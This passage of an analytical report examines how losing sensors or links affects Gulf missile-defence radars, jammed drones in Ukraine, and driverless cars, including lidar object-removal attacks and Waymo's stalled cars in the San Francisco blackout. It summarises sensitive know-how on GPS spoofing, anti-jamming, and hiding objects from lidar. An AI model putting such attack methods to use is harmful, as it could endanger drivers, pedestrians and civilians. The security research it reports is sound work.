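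A satellite image of 3 March showed debris from one face of the AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar and water from firefighting. Photographs published in April showed burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist notes that no official had described the damage and that the pictures don't show whether the radar still partly worked or could be repaired. Sam Lair of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified the damaged face as the north-eastern one. Each face covers about a third of the horizon, so even if the other two still worked, the radar would have lost much of its view towards Iran while keeping its view towards Yemen.

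In Kuwait, satellite images showed several damaged radar domes at Camp Arifjan, and the government confirmed the damage.

The evidence from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates is weaker. Images show that Iran hit a building or tent in Saudi Arabia that housed an AN/TPY-2 radar in January, but not whether the radar was still inside. At two sites in the Emirates, the radars are sometimes kept in vehicle sheds. Beaule and colleagues describe two expensive radars there as visibly damaged, but according to TWZ the extent of the damage is unclear.

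A video shows a drone hitting a large dome at the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Beaule and colleagues count it among the radars, but TWZ reports that later images point to satellite communication terminals, which sit inside similar domes. Iran also claimed a drone attack on radars at Sdot Micha in Israel, but TWZ could not verify the claim.

The figure of ten counts the places Iran attacked. It put fewer radars than that out of action, and the number is uncertain. Two of the well-documented losses were still serious. An AN/TPY-2 costs between $250 million and $500 million, depending on the source. The radar in Qatar, which appears to be the only one of its kind in the region, was part of a $1.1 billion sale in 2013.

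### What the other sensors could replace

The Gulf defences worked less well but did not collapse. The United States and its allies had other radars on land and on ships, plus satellites, and had linked many of them so that one sensor could direct weapons normally guided by another. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, told Beaule and colleagues that losing one AN/TPY-2 radar leaves the defence "just partially blinded".

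A missile-defence network can make up for some losses better than others. Satellites can still detect a launch when every radar in the region is down, but the older ones don't track the missile for the rest of its flight. A ship's radar can track missiles well, but only from where the ship is, and a ship that moves to cover one gap may open another. Few radars can match the AN/TPY-2's precision or the AN/FPS-132's range.

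Warning time is the hardest thing to replace after a radar is lost. Defenders would have 500 seconds to respond to a missile approaching at two kilometres per second if they started tracking it 1,000 kilometres away, but only 200 seconds if they had to rely on a radar that picked it up at 400 kilometres.

Less time also means fewer interceptors. Suppose that each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, independently of the others. A crew with enough time fires one, checks the result, and fires a second only if the first missed. On average this uses

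$$1+0.2=1.2$$

interceptors for each missile, and 4% of missiles get through. A crew without time to check has to fire both at once for the same protection, and uses two every time. A stock of 120 interceptors would then be enough for 60 missiles instead of 100. The defence might look as good as ever for days and then run out early.

Fewer radars also make false alarms harder to catch. Without a second radar to check against, a commander with three minutes to decide may have to act on a false track. TWZ points out that this matters most for radars that watch for nuclear attack.

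It is not clear how much the radar losses helped Iran. According to figures that Beaule and colleagues compiled from the Emirates' defence ministry, about 5% of missiles and drones got through until 9 March, and 25% on 10 March. The ministry then stopped publishing complete data. The jump came more than a week after the strikes on the radar sites, so the loss of radars alone doesn't explain it well. A shortage of interceptors, a different mix of weapons or bad luck on one day would also fit the figures. TWZ mentions claims that damaged radars had delayed warnings in Israel, but it could not find the original source.

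A network of sensors depends on communications, as the Gaza border system did. Iran hit satellite terminals or dishes at several bases, and TWZ reports clear signs that communications were a major target. A distant radar can stand in for a destroyed one only if its data arrives within seconds. An attacker who cuts that link by destroying an antenna gets much of the benefit of destroying the distant radar itself.

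### Protecting sensors and replacing them

Engineers can't encase a radar in concrete, because it has to send and receive radio waves. A dome protects it from the weather but not from drones, and according to TWZ, a grenade-sized charge can disable one of these radars for a long time. Armour can still protect the generators, cooling equipment and crew. It might have helped more in Gaza, where the communication towers' generators stood at ground level.

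Guns and short-range missiles can protect a radar from drones. Taiwan guards its own giant early-warning radar with several weapons, including a rapid-fire gun that normally defends warships. The gun needs a sensor that can detect low aircraft. A drone flying at 100 metres stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is about 40 kilometres away. At 180 kilometres per hour, it then takes about 13 minutes to arrive, which is plenty of time to respond if someone is looking for it. But an enemy can count the guns in a fixed defence and send more drones than they can stop. If a drone costs $50,000, 6,000 of them would cost as much as a $300 million radar.

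Moving a radar helps protect it from an enemy who aims at map coordinates. The AN/TPY-2 can travel by road, but it wasn't designed to move often or quickly, and it can't detect anything while it is moving. The radar in Qatar can't move at all. Decoys and spare shelters may be more practical for the smaller AN/TPY-2. In the Saudi and Emirati cases, analysts with satellite images couldn't tell whether a radar was inside the building that Iran hit, which gives some idea of the value of these measures. With one radar and four identical shelters, an attacker who destroys one shelter has a 25% chance of hitting the radar. Decoys and spare shelters work less well once the radar is switched on, because some weapons can home in on its signal, so a good decoy has to transmit too.

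Alberque expects the United States to look for defences that are more mobile and easier to replace. More and cheaper sensors would suit that aim, but small radars don't see as far. For a radar that searches a given area of sky in a given time, the range $R$ depends on its average power $P$ and antenna area $A$ roughly as

$$R\propto (PA)^{1/4}$$

so a radar with a sixteenth of the product $PA$ sees half as far. Sixteen of these could replace a single large one, and the loss of three would leave thirteen. But each would detect the missile in the example above at 500 kilometres instead of 1,000, which halves the warning to 250 seconds. The owner can win the time back by placing the small radars closer to Iran, where Iran can hit them more easily. A mixed force seems the best answer: a few large radars for warning, and enough small ones to keep the interceptors useful after the large ones are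 gone.

The horizon limits satellites less than ground radars, and drones cannot reach them. The American military has begun to field a constellation that tracks missiles in mid-flight, using many small satellites so that losing a few matters less. TWZ judged in March 2026 that space sensors were still years away from the necessary scale. Other countries are also developing anti-satellite weapons, and the satellites' data still has to reach an antenna on the ground.

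The obvious remedy for a border is to keep troops nearby, but Israeli accounts disagree about how much this would have helped. Eyal Hulata, a former head of Israel's National Security Council, told Rubin and Morris that there weren't enough soldiers. Page doubts that more soldiers could have stopped an assault of that size, because the rockets and drones pinned down those who were there.

The fighting at two villages suggests that both are partly right. At Netiv HaAsara, three attackers who had landed by paraglider faced 37 soldiers and killed 17 civilians. Four of the soldiers had a radio with a flat battery and no spare, and waited at the entrance for half an hour for someone to send a location. At Kibbutz Erez, a local security team of eight fought 20 to 30 attackers for about three hours and kept them out, its leader told PBS. The team had worse weapons than the soldiers, but it could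 see the attackers and didn't wait for instructions. Troops are a good fallback for a blinded sensor network only if they have practised fighting without it.

The Nahal Oz investigators recommended a minimum number of soldiers at the outpost at all times and an end to bases shared by several units that don't know one another. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* reports that the Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later published his own assessment of the failures and the corrective steps they required. In the Gulf, the first known decision was to send another AN/TPY-2 radar to Jordan as a like-for-like replacement. That was probably the only quick option, but every radar sent there has to come from somewhere else. According to figures that TWZ reproduced in March 2026, Saudi Arabia was waiting for six more and the US Army had none on order.

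## Drones that lose navigation and radio contact

Iran had to hit a radar to disable it, but an opponent can stop most drones by cutting off the radio signals they need from satellites, an operator, or both. Russia and Ukraine have been doing this to each other's drones since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

One of the main targets of Ukraine's air defence is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds itself as the Geran. The basic model uses no AI. It flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, and explodes there. Ukraine jams the Shaheds' navigation and also sends up small interceptor drones, which ram them or explode close by. People fly most interceptors by hand over radio links, which Russia tries to jam. Engineers on both sides have added onboard guidance, largely to replace links that jamming can cut.

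### Why satellite navigation is easy to jam

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. American GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are weaker than the background noise at the ground. The receiver can detect them only by searching for a known pattern. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 20 kilometres away, a thousand times closer than a satellite, produces a signal a million times stronger at the same transmitting power. Extra satellites don't help much, since the jammer's noise hides all their signals.

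Jamming drowns out navigation signals with noise, leaving the drone's receiver without a position, though the drone can at least detect this. Spoofing sends imitation signals with slightly wrong timing, so the receiver calculates a false position. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error produces a large position error, and the drone flies to the wrong place. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civilian ones, but both can be jammed.

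The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes a spoofing network called Pokrova that can push some Shaheds off course without using ammunition. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Redirect Shahed Drones* cites figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. According to these figures, Ukraine forced 50 of 110 drones (45%) off course on the night of 1 December 2024, compared with 22% in October. The true effect could be smaller, because the 110 included decoys, and a cheap decoy that strays on its own may look the same as a Shahed diverted by jamming.

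### Losing position, video or commands

Many interceptors were developed from first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles that show the front camera's video. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the pilot's commands travel on one channel and the video comes back on another. A drone that also uses satellite navigation therefore has three links that can fail.

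If a drone loses its position, its pilot can still steer using the video, but a Shahed without a pilot can't be steered this way. If the video fails, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see to aim. If the commands fail, the pilot can't steer, even if the video still works. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the drone then crashes, or returns to base if it has that capability. Returning normally requires a position, so a drone that has lost both its position and its command link may be unable to return.

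Radio links can fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block the signal, so a drone that descends behind one can lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. Fog can make even a working video link useless by obscuring the camera's view. The Star's *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes soldiers in the Kharkiv region who gave up a mission on a March night for this reason.

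### How often jamming works

Published success rates depend heavily on who counted. *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (7th Air Assault Corps, 2025) reports a Ukrainian unit's claim that it suppresses up to 95% of enemy drones by electronic warfare (EW), which includes jamming and spoofing. Because the claim is "up to" 95%, the figure could come from a single good day, and the unit published it on a holiday honouring its jamming specialists.

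*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone makers. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote it. Front-line operators told her that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15% of their missions. Even highly skilled pilots typically manage only 30 to 50%, so jamming can't account for more than the 50 to 70% of their missions that fail. The paper lists three other causes of failure, which are pilot error, blocked radio signals and moving targets. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told Bondar that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

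Evidence of change over time is better for GMLRS, an American guided rocket that combines satellite navigation with onboard instruments. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that Ukraine's military gave to researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The share of rockets that hit fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023–2024, and was often about 8% in 2025. Jamming contributed significantly to the fall, but Russia also learned to shoot down more of the rockets, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

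### Interceptors that lose their pilots

Ukraine needs cheap interceptors because missiles would run out. Russia launched more than 41,500 Shaheds in the first seven months of 2026, almost 200 a day, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. The same article puts the price of an interceptor at $1,000 to $2,000, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* gives $3,000 to $5,000. A Shahed can cost more than $100,000. Interceptors account for 30% of all the drones Ukraine destroys, according to a Ukrainian air force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

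Sky Fortress, a network of acoustic sensors, helps locate Shahed drones for interceptors by detecting the sound of their engines. According to the Snake Island Institute, the network had more than 14,000 sensors by 2025, each costing roughly $400 to $1,000. Radio jamming can't block the sound, but the sensors still have to send their detections over a network.

Officials give similar success rates for interceptors. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* puts the rate above 60%, and President Zelenskyy has given an average of 68%. It isn't clear whether either figure counts flights that crews cancelled because of fog. Sending a second interceptor of the same kind often helps less than these rates suggest, because fog blinds both cameras and one jammer may cut both links.

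Russia has begun to exploit interceptor drones' reliance on a radio link to their pilots. In May 2026 Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, said that some Shaheds now carry jammers on the rear to suppress interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. An interceptor has to fly towards the jammer, so its link gets worse as it approaches and may fail in the last seconds, when aim matters most. Vyskub declined to call this a "super innovation", and he may be right, because the jammer does little against an interceptor that no longer needs its pilot in those last seconds.

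### Protecting the signal

The first protection against jamming is a better antenna. Russia has fitted Shaheds with antennas made of several elements, each of which receives a jammer's signal at a slightly different moment. A processor can combine the elements' signals so that whatever comes from the jammer's direction cancels out. An antenna with $n$ elements can in theory cancel signals from $n-1$ directions. The Snake Island Institute reports an increase from eight elements to 16, which would raise the limit from seven jammers to 15. Defenders can respond by placing more jammers in more locations. Even when the antenna overcomes the jamming, defenders may benefit if the drone is more expensive to build. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a RUSI study, finds that Russian attack drones became steadily more expensive as Russia tried to overcome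 jamming, gunfire and interceptors.

Radios can also avoid jamming by changing frequency. In 2023 drones used only a few standard frequencies, which made them easy to jam. The American company Skydio had built its X2 drone around fixed frequencies to meet military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements assumed wars with little jamming, like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the X2 did badly in Ukraine. If a radio hops quickly among 100 channels, a jammer must either follow it or spread its power over all of them, which leaves 1% for each. A jammer can still block the radio if it is fast enough to follow the hops or strong enough to cover every channel.

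Russia has also tried using networks it doesn't own, putting modems with Ukrainian SIM cards on some Shaheds and Starlink satellite terminals on others. These links are awkward to jam, since Ukraine can't jam its own mobile network without cutting off its own people, but the network's owner can switch the link off. In February 2026, at the request of Ukraine's defence ministry, Starlink's operator SpaceX began restricting the terminals Russia was using and planned to let only verified ones connect. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia has been looking for replacements and using mesh networks, in which drones or ground stations relay signals. A mesh can keep working after losing one relay if another is in range.

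A drone can avoid using radio by unwinding a fibre-optic cable as it flies. The cable carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator as light, so jamming has no effect. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia was the first to use FPV drones with such cables. The cable can snag or break, its weight reduces the payload the drone can carry, and its length limits the drone's range. These limits may be acceptable at the front, but not for a Shahed that flies hundreds of kilometres, and a cable would hinder an interceptor in a fast chase.

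### Navigating without the signal

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Instruments on the drone measure its acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to get speed and then position. Nobody can jam this from a distance, but small errors add up too. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error after time $t$ of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

With an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. An error of only 0.06 degrees in the computer's estimate of the drone's tilt is enough to cause this, because the computer then counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

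A drone drifts further off course the longer it is without a navigation signal. An interceptor that loses the signal for ten seconds drifts by half a metre. A Ukrainian long-range drone has to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, according to CSIS. At 180 kilometres per hour that takes 20 minutes, and the same instrument error would put the drone 7.2 kilometres off course, enough to miss an airfield. An instrument with a hundredth of the error would reduce the drift to 72 metres, but would cost more.

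A camera can correct the drift. Someone in the Ukrainian drone industry told Bondar that some long-range drones compare the ground below with satellite and terrain data stored on board. Each match gives the drone a fresh position. If each match also corrects the drone's estimate of its speed, one match a minute would keep the error in the example to about 18 metres. Matching can also expose spoofing, when the position from satellite navigation differs from the one found with the camera.

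Fog, low cloud and darkness can prevent a drone from matching camera images to a stored map, as can open water, fresh snow or a landscape that has changed since the map was made. Skydio's newer drone estimates its movement from features on the ground. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the camera had too few usable features from higher up. The company says better software has raised the limit to 300 metres.

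### Letting the drone finish the approach

Onboard recognition replaces the pilot for the last part of the flight. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, the pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone. The module costs about $50 to $100. In combat, such systems can recognise targets from one kilometre away on average. The portable jammers that protect Russian equipment reach only about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can hand over control before the radio link fails.

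Ukraine has applied the same idea to interceptors. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports the defence minister's claim that an interceptor downed a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated. According to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*, the operator chooses the enemy drone on a screen and orders the attack, then the interceptor calculates its path, locks on and completes the attack. This interception shows that the method can work, but doesn't establish how often it succeeds.

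CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attack drones from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which makes them more reliable than a single manufacturer's claim. However, some of these people sell the systems, and nobody compared drones with and without autonomous navigation on the same missions. The gain also depends on the pilot. For one who already succeeds 40% of the time, a 75% success rate would be slightly less than double. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a successful strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

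The technology was also still rare. In 2024, Ukraine made nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that the AI in use handles individual functions such as navigation or target recognition, but not the whole process from finding a target to striking it. Decoys and camouflage can fool the recognition software, so developers keep retraining it on new footage.

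In December 2026, on the day an attack on Kyiv and the surrounding region killed at least nine people, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that the city had one jamming system against Shaheds that use satellite navigation and another against those that operators steer by radio. He said Shaheds with autonomous guidance still got through and were hitting the city practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. He gave no numbers and did not explain how the guidance works. If he is right, jamming had spoiled the drones' aim without protecting people in the city, and the drones would have to be shot down to protect them.

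### What the operator gives up

Designers have to decide what a drone does when its link fails. It can fail closed, which means it lands, goes home or crashes, or it can fail open and carry on with its attack. Jamming creates strong pressure to build drones that fail open, because anyone with a jammer can stop a drone that fails closed.

The military case for autonomy is strong. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. The video can lag by two or three seconds, and a Shahed flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers 100 to 150 metres in that time. There is also a humanitarian case, because an interceptor that keeps working under jamming may save people a Shahed would have killed.

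The legal objection starts from the duty to take precautions. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attacker must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A drone that locks on to a truck a kilometre away and flies at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to arrive. If a bus stops beside the truck in that time and the link is down, the drone's operators can't call it off and may never learn that the bus was there.

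Supporters can reply that artillery shells can't be recalled either, and they are legal. That is a fair answer for a drone finishing a short attack on a target that a person has just examined, but not for one that searches an area and picks its own target, because no person has judged that target. The US Defense Department makes the same distinction, defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The lock-on systems described here don't meet that definition, but The Fourth Law and others are working towards drones that complete a whole mission in radio silence.

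CSIS says Ukraine keeps a "human in the loop", with operators able to override a drone's autonomous functions. But an override needs a working link, and the onboard guidance is meant for when the link fails. If jamming cuts the link, the last human decision is the one the pilot made before losing it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

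A working radio link lets an operator stop an attack, but some operators don't want to. The Institute for the Study of War has collected cases from August to December 2025 in which Russian FPV drones, which pilots fly by live video, struck civilian targets.

Autonomy is easiest to justify for interceptor drones, because a Shahed has no crew and few civilian objects in a wartime sky resemble one. A mistake could still kill people, since Ukraine also sends crewed helicopters and fighter jets against Shaheds. A sensible rule would let an interceptor finish the chase without its pilot, provided that a person chose the target, the flight stays within a set area and lasts only minutes, and the interceptor breaks off if it loses its lock. A drone that attacks people on the ground should by default break off if its link fails before a person has confirmed the target, even though this means jamming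 will sometimes succeed.

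## Driverless cars with blinded sensors or no reply from human helpers

A driverless car doesn't guard anything, but like a jammed drone it has to behave safely when information stops arriving. The best controlled experiments on cutting off an AI's perception also come from driverless cars, because researchers can buy the sensors, blind them on a closed road and measure the effect on the driving software, which nobody can do with a missile-defence radar in wartime. The driving software commonly uses neural networks to turn sensor readings into a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians.

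Driverless cars can also stop while their sensors still work, if the staff who advise them cannot answer quickly enough. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in the road for this reason.

### What each sensor contributes

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the car needs them to read traffic lights and signs. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, and it works poorly in darkness or glare. Radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, even in fog, but gives a coarse picture.

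Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, which takes 0.2 millionths of a second to return from an object 30 metres away. It gives much finer detail than radar. A spinning lidar repeats the measurement in every direction and produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots.

Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry all three types of sensor and continually compare their readings with a stored map, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Matching lidar readings to a map can also locate a car when satellite navigation fails, though *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a lidar attack on this kind of positioning.

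Combining the readings is called sensor fusion, and the rule for combining them determines which attacks work. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians and each report a pedestrian who isn't there 1% of the time, independently of each other. If the car brakes only when both detect someone, it misses

$$1-0.95^2 \approx 0.098$$

or about 10% of pedestrians, but it almost never brakes for nothing. If it brakes when either one detects someone, it misses only 0.25% but brakes needlessly about 2% of the time.

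Suppose an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar's readings. A car that needs both the camera and lidar to agree will miss the pedestrian every time, while a car that accepts either will miss 5%, as it would with a camera alone. If the attacker adds a false pedestrian instead, the car that accepts either sensor will brake every time, and the other car hardly ever will. With only two sensors, a car can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is right. Radar can provide a third reading, but it is weaker evidence for pedestrians because they reflect radio waves much less than vehicles do.

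### Removing a pedestrian from the readings

Early experiments tried to add false objects to the sensor data. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simply sending false echoes never made Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detect an obstacle. A real vehicle produced far more points, over a wider angle, than the false echoes did.

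*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that hides real objects from a car's lidar. A lidar normally keeps the strongest echo from each direction and discards echoes that seem to come from within about a metre, which are often reflections from raindrops or the car's own roof. A strong false echo that seems to come from within that distance replaces the real one and is then discarded too, so the attacker can hide an object without imitating the shape of anything.

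The lidar was a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning model with 16 lasers. Indoors, the attack reliably emptied a slice of the lidar's view up to 45 degrees wide. Outdoors, it worked at up to ten metres but weakened with distance and in daylight.

To test sensor fusion, Cao and colleagues took recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles on real streets and deleted the lidar points that the attack would have removed. The camera images stayed intact. They then ran three programs that combine cameras and lidar, with these detection rates:

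| Program | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, attack | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Autoware did worst because it confirms an obstacle only if the camera's detection and the lidar's overlap by at least half. If the lidar detects nothing, the overlap is zero, so Autoware can't confirm the obstacle even with a good camera image. The other two programs need lidar points to work out where an object is. Having a second type of sensor gave these designs hardly any redundancy, because both sensors had to work.

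Even without an attack, Autoware missed more than a third of the pedestrians, although the researchers had picked ones that a lidar program recognised easily. The table is therefore good evidence that fusion can fail completely, but weak evidence of how often it would fail in a commercial robotaxi.

Cao and colleagues also attacked a moving car driving towards a traffic cone at about 5 kilometres per hour. They removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a 92.7% success rate, and all of them with an 83.6% success rate. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit pedestrians and stationary vehicles, in some cases when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the journey. The simulation assumed that every point in the attacked region vanished.

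The researchers proposed two ways to detect the attack. The better one, which examines the horizontal directions of the lidar points, caught every attack in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases. If that rate applied to each turn of a lidar that spins ten times a second, the car would get about seven false alarms an hour, too many for the car to make an emergency stop each time. Waiting for five alarms in a row would probably remove most of them, but a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels eight metres in that half-second.

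### Attacks at road speed

These results are for cars moving at 5 kilometres per hour, much slower than people normally drive. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked the lidar on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, starting from 110 metres away. Their removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. The car covers the 90 metres in between in 5.4 seconds.

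A car that detects the obstacle again at 20 metres has just enough room to stop if it brakes instantly. If its software needs half a second to react, the car travels 8.3 metres before braking, has 11.7 metres left, and hits the obstacle at about 39 kilometres per hour. An attack can therefore cause a serious crash even if it fails in the last moments before impact.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that rely on predicting the next pulse. Others mark their pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers added this marking to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also blocks many false echoes. Sato and colleagues developed an attack that still removed more than 96% of the points within a 20-degree window on all three commercial lidars they tested. They point out that more elaborate marking would need more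 laser power, which could shorten the lidar's range or harm people's eyes.

Sato and colleagues also tested a vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware. It failed to detect a car-sized object and crashed into it. According to the project's website, they ran this removal test at 5 kilometres per hour, at night, on a private road. Their high-speed experiments showed that an attacker can blind a fast car's sensor, but not that the car would then crash.

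### How far this applies to commercial cars

Neither team attacked a working robotaxi. Autoware and Apollo are open driving programs, while companies such as Waymo keep their software private. A commercial car may have several lidars in different places, and an attacker would then have to blind every one that covers the obstacle. Its software may also give the cameras and radar more weight. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of this research, removing an object from the lidar's readings can lead to a collision, but only if lidar dominates the fusion and the attack takes place close to the target and continues without much interruption.

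The roadside test assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. An attacker who only wants to hurt someone has easier methods. These reasons make a crash of this kind unlikely, but they don't make the cars immune. Without independent tests on commercial vehicles, outsiders can't tell how much protection the extra sensors give.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks a human helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the helper sends advice, which the car's software normally follows, rather than taking over the driving.

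Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out from noon without causing notable trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

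Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars by hand. From that percentage, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) estimates that there were as many as 64 such cases.

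According to city records, a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a different fire. One city bus or tram waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Most of the incidents reported to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service, because cars that have stopped taking passengers can still be standing in the road.

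Waymo blamed the backlog of requests to its human helpers. This seems a better explanation than the one some experts first suspected, that the blackout had knocked out mobile coverage and cut the cars off from their helpers. The hotline delays are consistent with overloaded staff, and most stalled cars eventually drove on. Waymo's explanation also fits the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

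### How a queue gets out of hand

The blackout was a common-cause failure. Each car had a human helper as a backup for its own judgement, but the blackout made hundreds of cars need help at once.

With invented figures, suppose that the cars send 100 requests a minute and the helpers can answer 20. After ten minutes, the number waiting is

$$(100-20)\times 10 = 800$$

and the car at the back of the queue waits another 40 minutes, even if no more requests arrive. Doubling the number of helpers leaves 600 cars waiting, and the last one waits 15 minutes. Getting the cars to send only 15 requests a minute prevents the queue altogether with the original staff.

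Early detection also shortens the wait. If the company notices the surge after two minutes and stops new requests, only 160 cars are waiting, and the last gets its answer in eight minutes.

Real queues can be worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can add delays beyond those caused by a shortage of helpers. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, helpers should answer the car at the front of each jam first, rather than answer requests in order of arrival, because a car with permission to go can't move until the one in front does.

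An attacker could exploit the same weakness without breaking into a car, by creating a situation that makes many cars flood the helpers with requests at once. A loss of mobile coverage would be worse than a queue, because no reply would arrive. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A second control centre would help if the first lost power, but not if both relied on a mobile network that was down.

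### What changed afterwards

Waymo now raises an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which accounts for the dark signals there and leads cars to send fewer requests. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Relying on them less is sensible, because the cars had handled most dark signals correctly. But the blackout marker is then worth protecting, because a false one could make cars less cautious where the lights still work.

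Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. San Francisco wanted the state to require companies to have emergency plans, test them with local agencies, and share data on where and for how long cars stall. The city has the stronger case, because its dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective answer from the hotline in June 2025, and an earthquake could knock out more traffic signals and also bring down mobile networks. Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 (date from Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that the company and the city agreed that first responders do too much of the work of moving disabled cars.

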